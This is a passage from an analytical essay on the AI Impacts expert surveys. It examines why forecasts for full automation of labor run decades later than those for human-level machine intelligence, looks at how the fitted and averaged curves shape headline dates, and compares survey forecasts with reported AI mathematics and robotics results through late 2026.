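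Each scenario in the economists' study describes what both software and robots can do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory, including with plumbing repairs. A respondent who expected highly capable software but clumsy robots would have had to choose the closest overall match, because no scenario describes that combination. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities whether experts expect manual skill to lag behind cognitive ability.

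Karger and colleagues also asked how the American labor force would be divided in 2050, which gives some idea of where economists expect people to keep working. The figures below are median shares of the labor force.

| Kind of work | 2025 | 2050 | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and analytical | 20.4% | 22.0% | About 20% |
| Skilled trades and industry | 13% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
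| Care and service | 46% | 52.5% | 57.1% |

Economists apparently don't see the trades as a refuge from AI. They expect care and service work to grow instead, and to grow more if AI improves quickly. But these are forecasts of employment, which depends on what people want to buy as well as on what machines can do. The categories are also too broad to isolate manual skill, because the industrial row combines factory work with construction and much care work is physical.

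In the rapid scenario, where machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the same economists expected 55.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% at the start of 2025. The share may stay that high partly because machines still can't do some tasks and partly because adoption is slow, a factor ESPAI respondents were supposed to ignore.

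## Does the way the questions were asked explain the gap?

People in the FAOL group gave dates for automating five particular jobs before they gave one for all jobs, while people in the HLMI group did not date any particular jobs first. The gap could therefore come partly from the questions AI Impacts asked beforehand, even if researchers take the two milestones to be the same event. That would be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it asks about.

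AI Impacts introduced this difference deliberately. In 2016 it wanted several routes to a forecast of human-level AI, to reduce the noise from biases it couldn't identify in advance, and one route was a series of questions about occupations. It concluded, "Asking people about specific jobs massively changes HLMI forecasts." That may be true, but the survey can't show it, because the FAOL group got a different milestone as well as different questions beforehand.

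### What each group saw first

In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts put both milestones in the first of seven steps. The HLMI group entered three numbers right after reading a definition. The FAOL group entered fifteen numbers before reaching the definition of FAOL, twelve for the four jobs and three for the job they had named as among the last to become automatable.

Neither group had yet seen the narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, which came in the fifth step. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, so HLMI respondents may have seen tasks first that year. The FAOL group's question order stayed the same.

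### The raw medians

In 2016, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question were 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. That 50-year gap is smaller than the 77 years between the combined forecasts. (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* prints a FAOL median of 100 years, which would make the gap 60 years.) In 2023, the raw medians for the same format were 20 and 70 years, again 50 years apart.

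The gap looks larger in the fixed-years answers from 2016. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 0.01% chance, which AI Impacts describes as a factor of a thousand. But only about fifty people gave the FAOL figure, and if a few more of them had written 1% instead of 0%, the factor might have been ten. The longer horizons allow a more reliable comparison. Researchers gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 3% chance within 50, so they rated FAOL ten times less likely even with an extra decade.

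The gap also appears at the early end of the combined forecasts. In an appendix, Grace and colleagues give the year by which each milestone has a 10% chance of being reached. That year was 11 years later for FAOL than for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 21 years later in 2022 and 10 years later in 2023.

### Anchoring on the dates just given

When people estimate something unfamiliar, they often start from a number they already have in mind and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The FAOL group had just forecast when a job that is especially hard to automate would be automated, with a median of 100 years, so anchoring on that answer would make their FAOL forecasts later. The HLMI group had no such number.

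The typical respondent gave roughly the same date for full automation as for the last job to be automated. This is only weak evidence of anchoring, because logically consistent answers would also be close together. Anyone who expects that priests won't be automated for a century has to put full automation at least a century away.

Anchoring can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups already disagreed before anyone named the last job to be automated. The FAOL group expected AI researchers to be automated in 50 years, while the HLMI group expected machines to be able to do everything in 40. The other dates in that grid were 10, 30 and 13.5 years, so anchoring on them would have pulled the date for AI researchers earlier, and something else made it late.

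### Examples that stand in for the whole

Nobody can consider every occupation, so a respondent might judge "all occupations" by the few they have just considered. Researchers expect two of the four jobs in the grid, surgeon and AI researcher, to last for decades, so this habit would also make FAOL forecasts later. HLMI respondents in 2022 had to supply their own examples of tasks. A machine-learning researcher would probably think of benchmarks, many of which AI had recently beaten.

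If HLMI respondents did see narrow tasks first in 2023, the effect would have been stronger. Researchers expected AI to manage most of those tasks within ten years, and someone who took them as typical would have given an earlier date for HLMI. But the gap also appears when respondents don't see the tasks first. It was widest in 2022, at 104 years, when AI Impacts showed people the tasks only after they had given their dates for HLMI.

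The size of the effect is a problem for this explanation. In 2016, someone who took the four jobs as typical and based their answer on the slowest to be automated would have said about 50 years, well short of 90. To give a longer forecast, they would have to count the job they named themselves, which AI Impacts had asked them to choose because it was extreme.

The earlier surveys don't show how much thinking about particular jobs changes a forecast for *all* jobs. Toby Walsh asked respondents to judge particular occupations, while Müller and Bostrom, as far as their questionnaire shows, didn't ask about any. But both surveys asked for forecasts about "most human professions", which allowed respondents to set aside the hard cases.

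### Spelling out the jobs that might be left

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people's probabilities depend on how someone describes an event. In their account, people weigh the support that comes to mind for a description against the support for its alternative:

P(event) = support for event / (support for event + support for alternative)

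People tend to judge a possibility more likely when it is described in more detail, because the detail reminds them of cases they would have overlooked. This is known as unpacking. For example, people tend to give "death from natural causes" a lower probability than the total they give to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately.

Unpacking predicts that listing jobs will lead people to give a later date for FAOL. Listing heart disease and cancer makes death seem more likely because each is a separate way to die. FAOL, however, requires every job to be automatable, so each job listed is a separate way for it to fail. FAOL fails to arrive by 2070 if surgeons are still needed, or if AI researchers are, or if priests are. If success and failure start with equal support, FAOL has a 50% chance. If thinking about surgeons and priests triples the support for failure, the chance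 drops to 25%.

Unpacking also fits the oddly late date forecast for AI researchers' work. In 2016, respondents thought it more likely that machines would still be unable to do this job after 50 years than that there would be any task machines couldn't do after 40. People asked about HLMI may have overlooked AI research, or they may have read "task" too narrowly to include it.

The same survey has a similar reversal on a different subject. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5%. Others estimated the chance of this happening through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself. The means were closer, at 16.2% and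 19.4%, and part of the jump between the medians is probably because people like round numbers. Still, AI researchers seem to make this kind of mistake too.

### How much can wording move a forecast?

The survey contains one framing effect that is hard to dispute. According to Grace and colleagues, people who got the fixed-years question in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 34 years, while those who got the fixed-probabilities question gave it an even chance within 17. Both questions defined HLMI the same way, and more than 800 people answered each.

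Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same effect in 2019, when forecast waits were 57% shorter with the fixed-probabilities format. In a statistical model that also included respondents' demographics, the format was the only significant predictor of their forecasts. AI Impacts had already seen the pattern in tests on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

A researcher with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive would give equivalent answers in either format. Changing the format doubles the predicted wait, which suggests that many respondents have no settled view and form one when they see the question. These respondents are also the most likely to be swayed by whatever they have just been thinking about.

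The format itself can't cause the gap, because AI Impacts gave each format to half of each group. If the fixed-years question makes dates later, it does so for both HLMI and FAOL. The raw gap also appears within each format. However, the last horizon in the fixed-years question is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, because of a 2016 mistake that AI Impacts kept for consistency. This could slightly affect the fitted curves, but not the fixed-probabilities answers, where the gap is just as clear.

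Changing the question format doubles the forecast wait for HLMI, which gives a scale for judging the gap. The combined 2023 forecasts put HLMI 24 years away and FAOL 93, a ratio of almost four, or two doublings. In the raw fixed-probabilities medians, the ratio was 2.25 in 2016 and 3.5 in 2023. To explain the whole gap, the preliminary questions would need to have between one and two times the effect of the format. That is a large effect, but not an absurd one, given that respondents had to provide fifteen extra numbers and search for the job that would be hardest to automate.

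*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and others, 2023) reports a much bigger effect. College graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when asked in a different way. AI Impacts explains that these people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". It adds that, to its knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once.

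Other changes made no detectable difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked people about AI safety research and showed half of them an extra example of it, about bias in AI models. Their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. But that question asked for an opinion about priorities, which people may hold more firmly than a forecast of a date.

### Objections to calling it a framing effect

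Calling the gap a "framing effect" leaves its cause open. Anchoring and unpacking would both produce a late FAOL date, and the term doesn't distinguish between them or establish that either is at work.

The gap also counts as a framing effect only "insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event", as Grace and colleagues note. The 2017 paper on the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describes the FAOL question as "logically similar", which is a weaker claim than equivalence. A researcher who reads "task" narrowly has a different belief about each question and so gives a different date for each.

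*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the gap as a framing effect, but it uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers only *most* human professions. Under that definition, the two questions would be about different events, and a later date for *all* labor would be sensible.

The gap has now appeared in three surveys, with different respondents and after large changes in AI. This repetition is good evidence against chance but weak evidence against an effect of wording, because AI Impacts keeps the questions almost identical from year to year so that it can measure changes in opinion. If the fifteen preliminary numbers push FAOL forecasts later, they will do so in every survey.

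Even if the preliminary questions were shown to cause the gap, that would not make 2047 the better forecast. Someone who expects a new kitchen to take six weeks might say four months after listing the plumber, the electrician, the tiler and the inspector, and the second estimate is probably better. Thinking about surgeons may likewise correct a careless forecast for "every task". It may also overcorrect, since AI Impacts asks people to think about the hardest job they can come up with but not about how quickly AI might improve.

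### Experiments that would separate the causes

The published surveys cover only two of the four combinations of milestone and preliminary questions. The table shows the time until a 50% chance of each milestone in the 2023 combined forecasts.

| | No jobs dated first | Five jobs dated first |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 24 years | No data |
| FAOL | No data | 93 years |

AI Impacts could test the missing combinations by moving the job questions. It would ask some respondents about FAOL before any particular job, and others about the five jobs before HLMI. If the job questions cause the whole gap, the forecast for FAOL should be near 24 years when asked first, and the forecast for HLMI should be near 93 years when asked after the jobs. If people mean different things by the two milestones, FAOL should stay near 93 years and HLMI near 24 wherever the job questions go. Results in between would show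 how much each explanation contributes.

A rough calculation suggests that about 40 people per version would usually be enough to detect a doubling of the wait, even with answers as widely spread as those for FAOL. AI Impacts could divert about a hundred respondents to this test and still keep its long-running series intact.

Changing the preliminary questions would help to tell the mechanisms apart:

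- To test for typical examples, replace surgeon and AI researcher with cashier and data-entry clerk. FAOL should then come earlier.
- To test for anchoring, keep the four jobs but drop the question about the last one. FAOL should fall towards the date for AI researchers.
- To test for unpacking, show people a long list of hard jobs without asking for any dates. FAOL should still come out late, although there would be no numbers to anchor on.

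Another approach is to ask the same people for both dates, in random order. Their first answers would reproduce the existing comparison between groups, and their second would show how they answer after considering both milestones. Someone who thinks the automation of jobs will lag that of tasks by decades will keep the dates apart and can explain why. Someone who had overlooked the connection will probably move the dates closer together, and it matters which one they change. If people who start with HLMI at 20 years then give 25 for FAOL, while people who start with FAOL at 70 years then give 65 for HLMI, each group is just fitting its second answer to its first, and neither date deserves much trust. Some respondents may assume that the two questions require different answers, so the survey should also ask for their reasons.

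No published ESPAI results include any of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, but these people answered questions about HLMI both times. For 2024, AI Impacts' announcement describes no test of question order or the choice of jobs.

### Checks on answers already collected

Some tests need only the published answers, because AI Impacts assigned many of the questions at random.

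One check would use the narrow tasks. Each respondent saw four of them, and some people happened to draw harder ones than others, such as proving publishable theorems. If people use these examples to interpret "every task", those who saw harder tasks should have given later dates for HLMI. The measure of a task's difficulty should be the average forecast across all respondents rather than the respondent's own, because optimists give early dates for everything. This check works only where people saw the tasks before the HLMI question. In 2022 they saw them afterwards, so that year's data should show no effect and can serve as a control if the order was different in 2023.

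In 2022, both groups forecast dates for their milestone first and then for narrow tasks from the same list. If thinking about surgeons and the last jobs to be automated had made the FAOL group more cautious about AI in general, that group should also have given later dates than the HLMI group for tasks such as folding laundry. If the two groups' task dates match, any effect of the job questions was limited to forecasts about jobs.

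The data contain a partial substitute for asking the same people both questions. In 2023, 282 people estimated how likely machines were to be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the parts of the survey independently, so roughly 90 of the 282 should also have forecast when FAOL would arrive. Suppose one of these people gave FAOL an even chance of arriving within 100 years and was 90% sure that machines would be vastly better at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. To be consistent, that person must give at least a 40% chance that HLMI is 70 or more years away. The HLMI group's combined forecast gives only a little over 20% to dates that late. If many of the 90 gave answers like these, they don't believe that jobs lag tasks by seven decades, and would have put HLMI far later than the people AI Impacts asked about it directly.

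## How averaging the answers produces a date like 2116

The 2116 date is a point on an averaged curve, so anyone in the FAOL group may not have given that date or believe in it. Some of the choices made in constructing the curve affect FAOL more than HLMI, so the calculation itself could be widening the gap between the two forecasts.

### From three numbers to one date

Someone who gave exactly the median fixed-probabilities answers for FAOL in 2023 put its probability at 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70 years and 90% within 100 years.

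Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. It gives the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years as

F(*t*) = 1 / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*) × ∫₀^*t* *s*^(*k*−1) e^(−*s*/θ) d*s*.

Two numbers determine the curve, its shape *k* and its scale θ. The shape sets how the yearly chance of arrival changes, given that the milestone hasn't arrived yet. If *k* is 1, that chance is the same every year, and if *k* is well above 1, it starts near zero and grows. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%.

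For each person, a computer looks for the *k* and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the three pairs (*t*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ), by minimizing the sum of the squared misses:

Σ (*p*ⱼ − F(*t*ⱼ))².

The combined forecast for any year is the plain average of everyone's curves in that year:

F̄(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, the average for full automation of labor (FAOL) reaches that level after 93 years, in 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* introduced the method for the 2016 survey, in which the average reaches 50% after 122 years.

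Before averaging, Grace and colleagues also dropped any answers whose probabilities fell over time, and they treated any number of years between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year. If a respondent meant 2,500 years, they would have recorded the answer as the year 2500, which was 477 years away. This hardly affects the headline date, since either answer puts the milestone long after 2116.

### What happens to "never"

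Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the largest number any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they replaced them with 100,000,000 years. If someone wrote "never" for all three probabilities, the best-fitting curve reaches 50% in a hundred million years. Its value in 2116 is practically zero, and it would still be practically zero if the replacement had been one million years. This is why, as they report, the results don't depend on the number they picked.

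Very few people wrote "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is 784,000 years in the figures Tom Adamczewski compiled for AI Impacts. Nearly 390 people were asked in that format, so about three answers of 100 million years would be enough to produce that mean. Three people out of 774 cannot lower the combined curve by even half a percentage point.

The shape of the curve is a more serious problem, because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the same curves to their 2019 survey, point out that this assumption is strictly false, since a respondent may think HLMI will never arrive. Suppose someone gives 8% within 10 years, 16% within 20 and 35% within 50, but privately thinks the chance will never rise above 40%. The gamma curve that fits these answers has a constant yearly chance of HLMI arriving, and passes 50%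 after about 80 years.

Respondents who think full automation will never be possible cannot say so in the fixed-years format. In the fixed-probabilities format they can, but only if they think to type "never" where the form expects a number. Müller and Bostrom gave their respondents a box marked "never" next to each probability. If researchers doubt that full automation will ever be possible more often than they doubt that HLMI will, the gamma curves make FAOL look closer than researchers think it is, which would narrow the gap between the two forecasts.

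### Dates beyond the last question

The fixed-years question about FAOL stops at 50 years. A respondent might give a 0.01% chance within 20 years and a 3% chance within 50. (These were the median answers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, though no one person need have given both.) These two answers don't determine when the respondent thinks FAOL will have an even chance, so the date depends on the curve fitted to them.

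The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance, *h*, that matches the 3%:

(1 − *h*)^50 = 0.97, so *h* ≈ 0.061%.

An even chance then takes

50 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 1,138 years.

However, a constant annual chance implies a 1.2% chance within 20 years, about 120 times the respondent's other answer. A gamma curve with a shape of about 8.4 and a scale of about 13.0 years fits both answers and reaches 50% after about 105 years. Both curves give FAOL a 3% chance within 50 years, but they reach 50% about a thousand years apart.

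The gamma date is so much earlier because the respondent's probability rose 300-fold between year 20 and year 50, and the curve carries that acceleration forward. Oddly, a more optimistic answer about the near term would have made the date later. If the respondent had written 1% instead of 0.01% for 20 years, with the same 3% for 50, the rise would be gentler, the shape parameter would fall to about 1.2, and the gamma curve wouldn't reach 50% for about 710 years, six centuries later than with the original answers.

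Some respondents' answers give no basis for extrapolation. At least 15% of those who got the fixed-years question about FAOL in 2023 gave a chance of 0%, or one that rounds to 0%, even for 50 years. Three zeros fit any curve that stays near zero for 50 years, whether it rises in 2090 or 9000, so the fitted date depends on the software rather than the respondent's answers.

Extrapolation affects FAOL more than HLMI. In Adamczewski's figures for the 2023 fixed-years format, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, so about half the respondents reached an even chance within the range of the question. The median chance of FAOL was 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, so for at least half of those asked about FAOL, the even-chance date came from the fitted curve. A gamma curve through the two FAOL medians reaches 50% after about 160 years, while respondents who could give a date directly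 had a median of 70 years.

### An average of two camps

Averaging also distorts the result when people disagree as much as they do about FAOL. Adamczewski examined the spread of the individual curves in particular years. In 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the FAOL curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. By 2080 and 2100, they form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, a sharper split than the HLMI curves ever show.

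So 2116 is roughly the year when the people who expect full automation to have happened by then balance those who expect it to still be far off. It may not be close to many individuals' own dates.

The combined FAOL curve is also very flat. In Adamczewski's rerun, it takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, then another 733 years to reach 80%. The HLMI curve takes 16 and 63 years to cover the same ranges. On a flat curve, a small change in average opinion moves the date a long way. Just before the FAOL curve reaches 50%, each percentage point moves the date by about two years, and beyond 50% by more. This probably partly explains why the FAOL date has jumped by decades from one survey to the next while the HLMI date has moved much less.

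### Other curves and other averages

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis tests most of these choices on the 2023 answers. He starts with the gamma distribution, which has only two parameters and so can't generally pass through three points. He notes that the earlier analyses never justified choosing it. Some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

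He blames the squared misses, which treat an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. That lets the computer match two points exactly and ignore the third, and he estimates that it produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He prefers the log loss,

−Σ [*p*ⱼ ln F(*t*ⱼ) + (1 − *p*ⱼ) ln(1 − F(*t*ⱼ))],

which penalizes false certainty much more heavily. He also tried other standard distributions, and "flexible" curves of his own design that pass through all three points.

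None of this changed the combined forecasts much, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why. The result is reassuring about the gamma distribution but less so about extrapolation, because a curve that perfectly matches a respondent's answers at 10, 20 and 50 years may still not match what that person thinks about year 100.

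The type of average matters more. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, as the mean of 784,000 years shows. Even in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where nobody could enter a year after 5000, the mean date for a 50% chance was 2081 and the median 2040. The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But it fails here because so many of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

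Grace and colleagues combine the answers by taking the mean probability in each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median. If three people give chances of 0%, 10% and 95% for some year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The median is therefore lower than the mean in early years, when only a few optimists expect the milestone, and higher in later years, when only a few pessimists still doubt it. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced his changes as improvements, but Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He says he chose it for mathematical convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

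| Milestone | Curves and average | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row applies the original method to the same survey but gives 2110, while the published article gives 2116. This difference is a good reason not to treat 2116 as accurate to the year.

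Adamczewski also charts the two milestones separately, using flexible curves instead of gamma distributions and the median instead of the mean. The dates by which each milestone has a 50% chance are very close to the published ones, and the milestones stay far apart. This is the most direct evidence that neither the gamma distribution nor the mean causes the gap. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for HLMI alone. The curve they built from the median shape and median scale across respondents was steeper than the mean curve but reached 50% at almost the same date.

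### Pooling both questions into 2073

The table's last row combines the two milestones. Adamczewski pools all the answers, resamples the smaller FAOL group so that each milestone counts equally, and takes the median curve, which reaches 50% in 2073.

His main reason is practical. Most readers will remember one number, and when the survey offers two, they pick one. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for either milestone, six of them only for HLMI and one for both HLMI and FAOL. He also argues that the survey already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a great deal, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to that too.

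Averaging the HLMI and FAOL answers is harder to justify than averaging the two question formats. The two formats define the milestone in the same words, so averaging them combines two measurements of one belief. But it is disputed whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If they are, and respondents are just being inconsistent, 2073 is a sensible compromise. If people read "every task" as desk work or as well-specified problems, 2073 would be too late for what the HLMI group had in mind and too early for what the FAOL group did.

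Weighting the two questions equally is also a choice. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so counting every respondent once would make the pooled date earlier.

The pooled curve can also give a false impression of agreement. It climbs from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 years for FAOL in the table. Combining two groups that disagree by decades should not increase certainty. The curve is steep largely because it uses the median, which is unaffected by how far away the dissenters are. Adamczewski addresses this by shading the range of opinion around his curve. For 2048, the middle half of respondents range from a 1% to a 60% chance.

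He also advises against quoting any single year, including 2073, and suggests saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, still reports the survey as single years, 2047 for human-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full labor automation.

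### How much the method adds to the gap

The raw medians show how much of the gap remains without fitting curves or averaging different formats. The table compares the 2023 medians from the fixed-probabilities format with the combined forecasts. The last row is only a loose comparison because its raw answers are for a 90% chance, while its combined dates, from Adamczewski's rerun, are for 80%.

| Probability | Raw medians, HLMI and FAOL | Raw gap | Combined forecasts, HLMI and FAOL | Combined gap |
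|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 and 40 years | 35 years | 2027 and 2037 | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 and 70 years | 50 years | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| 90% (combined: 80%) | 50 and 100 years | 50 years | 2110 and 2843 | 733 years |

The raw answers are already five decades apart at 50% probability, so the calculation widens the gap but doesn't create it. It adds about 19 years, much of which likely comes from the extrapolated fixed-years answers.

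The method matters far more at the other probabilities. The 733-year gap comes mostly from averaging in people whose curves have barely started to rise. At 10%, averaging makes the date earlier instead. A minority of optimists is enough to lift the average to 10% by 2037, while the median respondent who was asked for that date put it 40 years away, in 2063. Citing 2037 as evidence that researchers take early full automation seriously therefore relies on the views of that minority.

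## How the forecast order compares with events up to late 2026

In 2023, respondents expected that a robot could wire a new house five to ten years before a machine could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Since then, AI has solved one Millennium Prize problem and helped a mathematician prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The best-known robots of 2025 could do only parts of hands-on jobs.

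This looks like Moravec's paradox, but it doesn't establish the physical explanation of the gap, tempting as it makes that explanation. The dates researchers gave in 2023 could have been influenced by an expectation that machines would master physical work later than mental work, but not by whether machines actually do.

### A famous open problem

In the survey's hardest mathematical task, a machine receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2050.

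OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, contains an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. An unreleased OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

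OpenAI's method closely matched the survey's description of the task. After hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, the company had its model attempt all six that were still open, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's timings of about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to write and check it in Lean. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the team hadn't expected the model to solve any of the six.

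The survey counts a task as feasible if a lab could do it within a year. By that rule, this task was already feasible in the autumn of 2025, because a lab did it within the following year. Respondents had put the date for a 50% chance of feasibility about 25 years later.

Even so, one early success doesn't prove the forecast was foolish. If the yearly chance never changed, an even chance within 27 years would imply a chance of about 7% within three:

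1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 0.07.

Events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. The 7% figure is also only a guide, because the fitted curve for this task may have a different shape.

A dispute about training data makes it slightly less certain that the "without more input" condition was met. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public. But The Pioneer reports that the company can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If it did, some unpublished human ideas may have reached the system, and the proof, though still correct, would be weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone.

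On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous of the two problems, but it is a poorer match for the survey task because the claimed proof took a great deal of expert input. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's comparison that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

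### Publishable theorems

Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish by 2045. OpenAI's October results come close to this. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

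That is about one family of results for every eleven problems. A mathematician who solved research problems at that rate, spending a few hours on each attempt, would be the most productive in history. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results on the Kakeya conjecture, a central problem in analysis, and on the theory of the strong nuclear force. It also announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some computing problems are, is false.

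The survey also requires the machine to come up with the theorems it proves. The October results don't show that, because the model was given its problems. This part of the task remains open on a strict reading, but on a looser one AI reached the milestone nearly twenty years before the even-chance date.

### Software and AI research

Respondents expected machines to find and patch one security flaw in a widely used open-source project within ten years. Three years later, in November 2026, OpenAI announced an autonomous system that had found, validated and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

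The evidence on AI research is less direct. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* concludes that the leading companies are close to handing the execution of their research to AI. If so, their AI is also close to doing the survey's task of running a machine-learning study and writing the paper, since a person supplies the question. A company's share of AI-written code doesn't show that its AI can write an acceptable paper. Still, it would be surprising if a lab whose AI can overturn a standard assumption in computer science couldn't use it to produce a decent machine-learning paper within a year. Respondents had given the survey's task an even chance of being achieved by 2042.

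### A solved problem and an automated mathematician

This doesn't mean that machines can do a mathematician's job, because much of the job can remain after a machine has helped with the hardest part, as happened with the Riemann proof.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody can read that much, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why.

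Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has started to explain the proof in a 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reduces the argument to thirteen statements in classical terms. It doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them.

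OpenAI has left similar work to people. It calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to make sense of the new results. A machine that only produces correct proofs also doesn't do the rest of a mathematician's job, such as teaching, refereeing papers, supervising students and deciding what the field should work on next.

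However, people may not keep these remaining tasks for long. They are explaining the proofs now partly because the proofs are only weeks old, and AI is already helping them. Explaining may also fall outside the definition, which excludes work where being human is an advantage in itself. If the purpose of mathematics is for *people* to understand it, a respondent might put explaining in that category.

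A high cost would count against automation of the job, but it doesn't count against the task. The Navier–Stokes proof took millions of dollars' worth of computing. The typical October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and few mathematicians would expect to settle an open problem for that price. So cost probably won't protect mathematicians for long, though it could protect surgeons and electricians, because the machines that replace them will need expensive bodies.

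### Surgery and trucking

The best-known robotics results come from 2025. Robots could do at least as much by late 2026, and some of the shortfalls may have shrunk since then.

In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot perform a central part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that hold the organ in place. The robot had learned from videos of surgeons. It completed the steps on all eight gallbladders from dead pigs without a person taking over, though more slowly than an expert surgeon.

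This was a real advance, because the anatomy varied from one organ to the next and the robot corrected some of its own mistakes. But dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and the robot did one stage of one operation, while the survey asks only about the surgeon's whole job.

Trucking had gone further. In spring 2025 the self-driving company Aurora began carrying customers' freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, although the software kept driving.

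Driving on a highway between two fixed depots, as on Aurora's first route, is the easiest part of a truck driver's job. Respondents gave truck driving an even chance of being automatable in the 2030s, and Aurora's route gives no reason to think that forecast was too early or too late.

### Laundry, running and wiring

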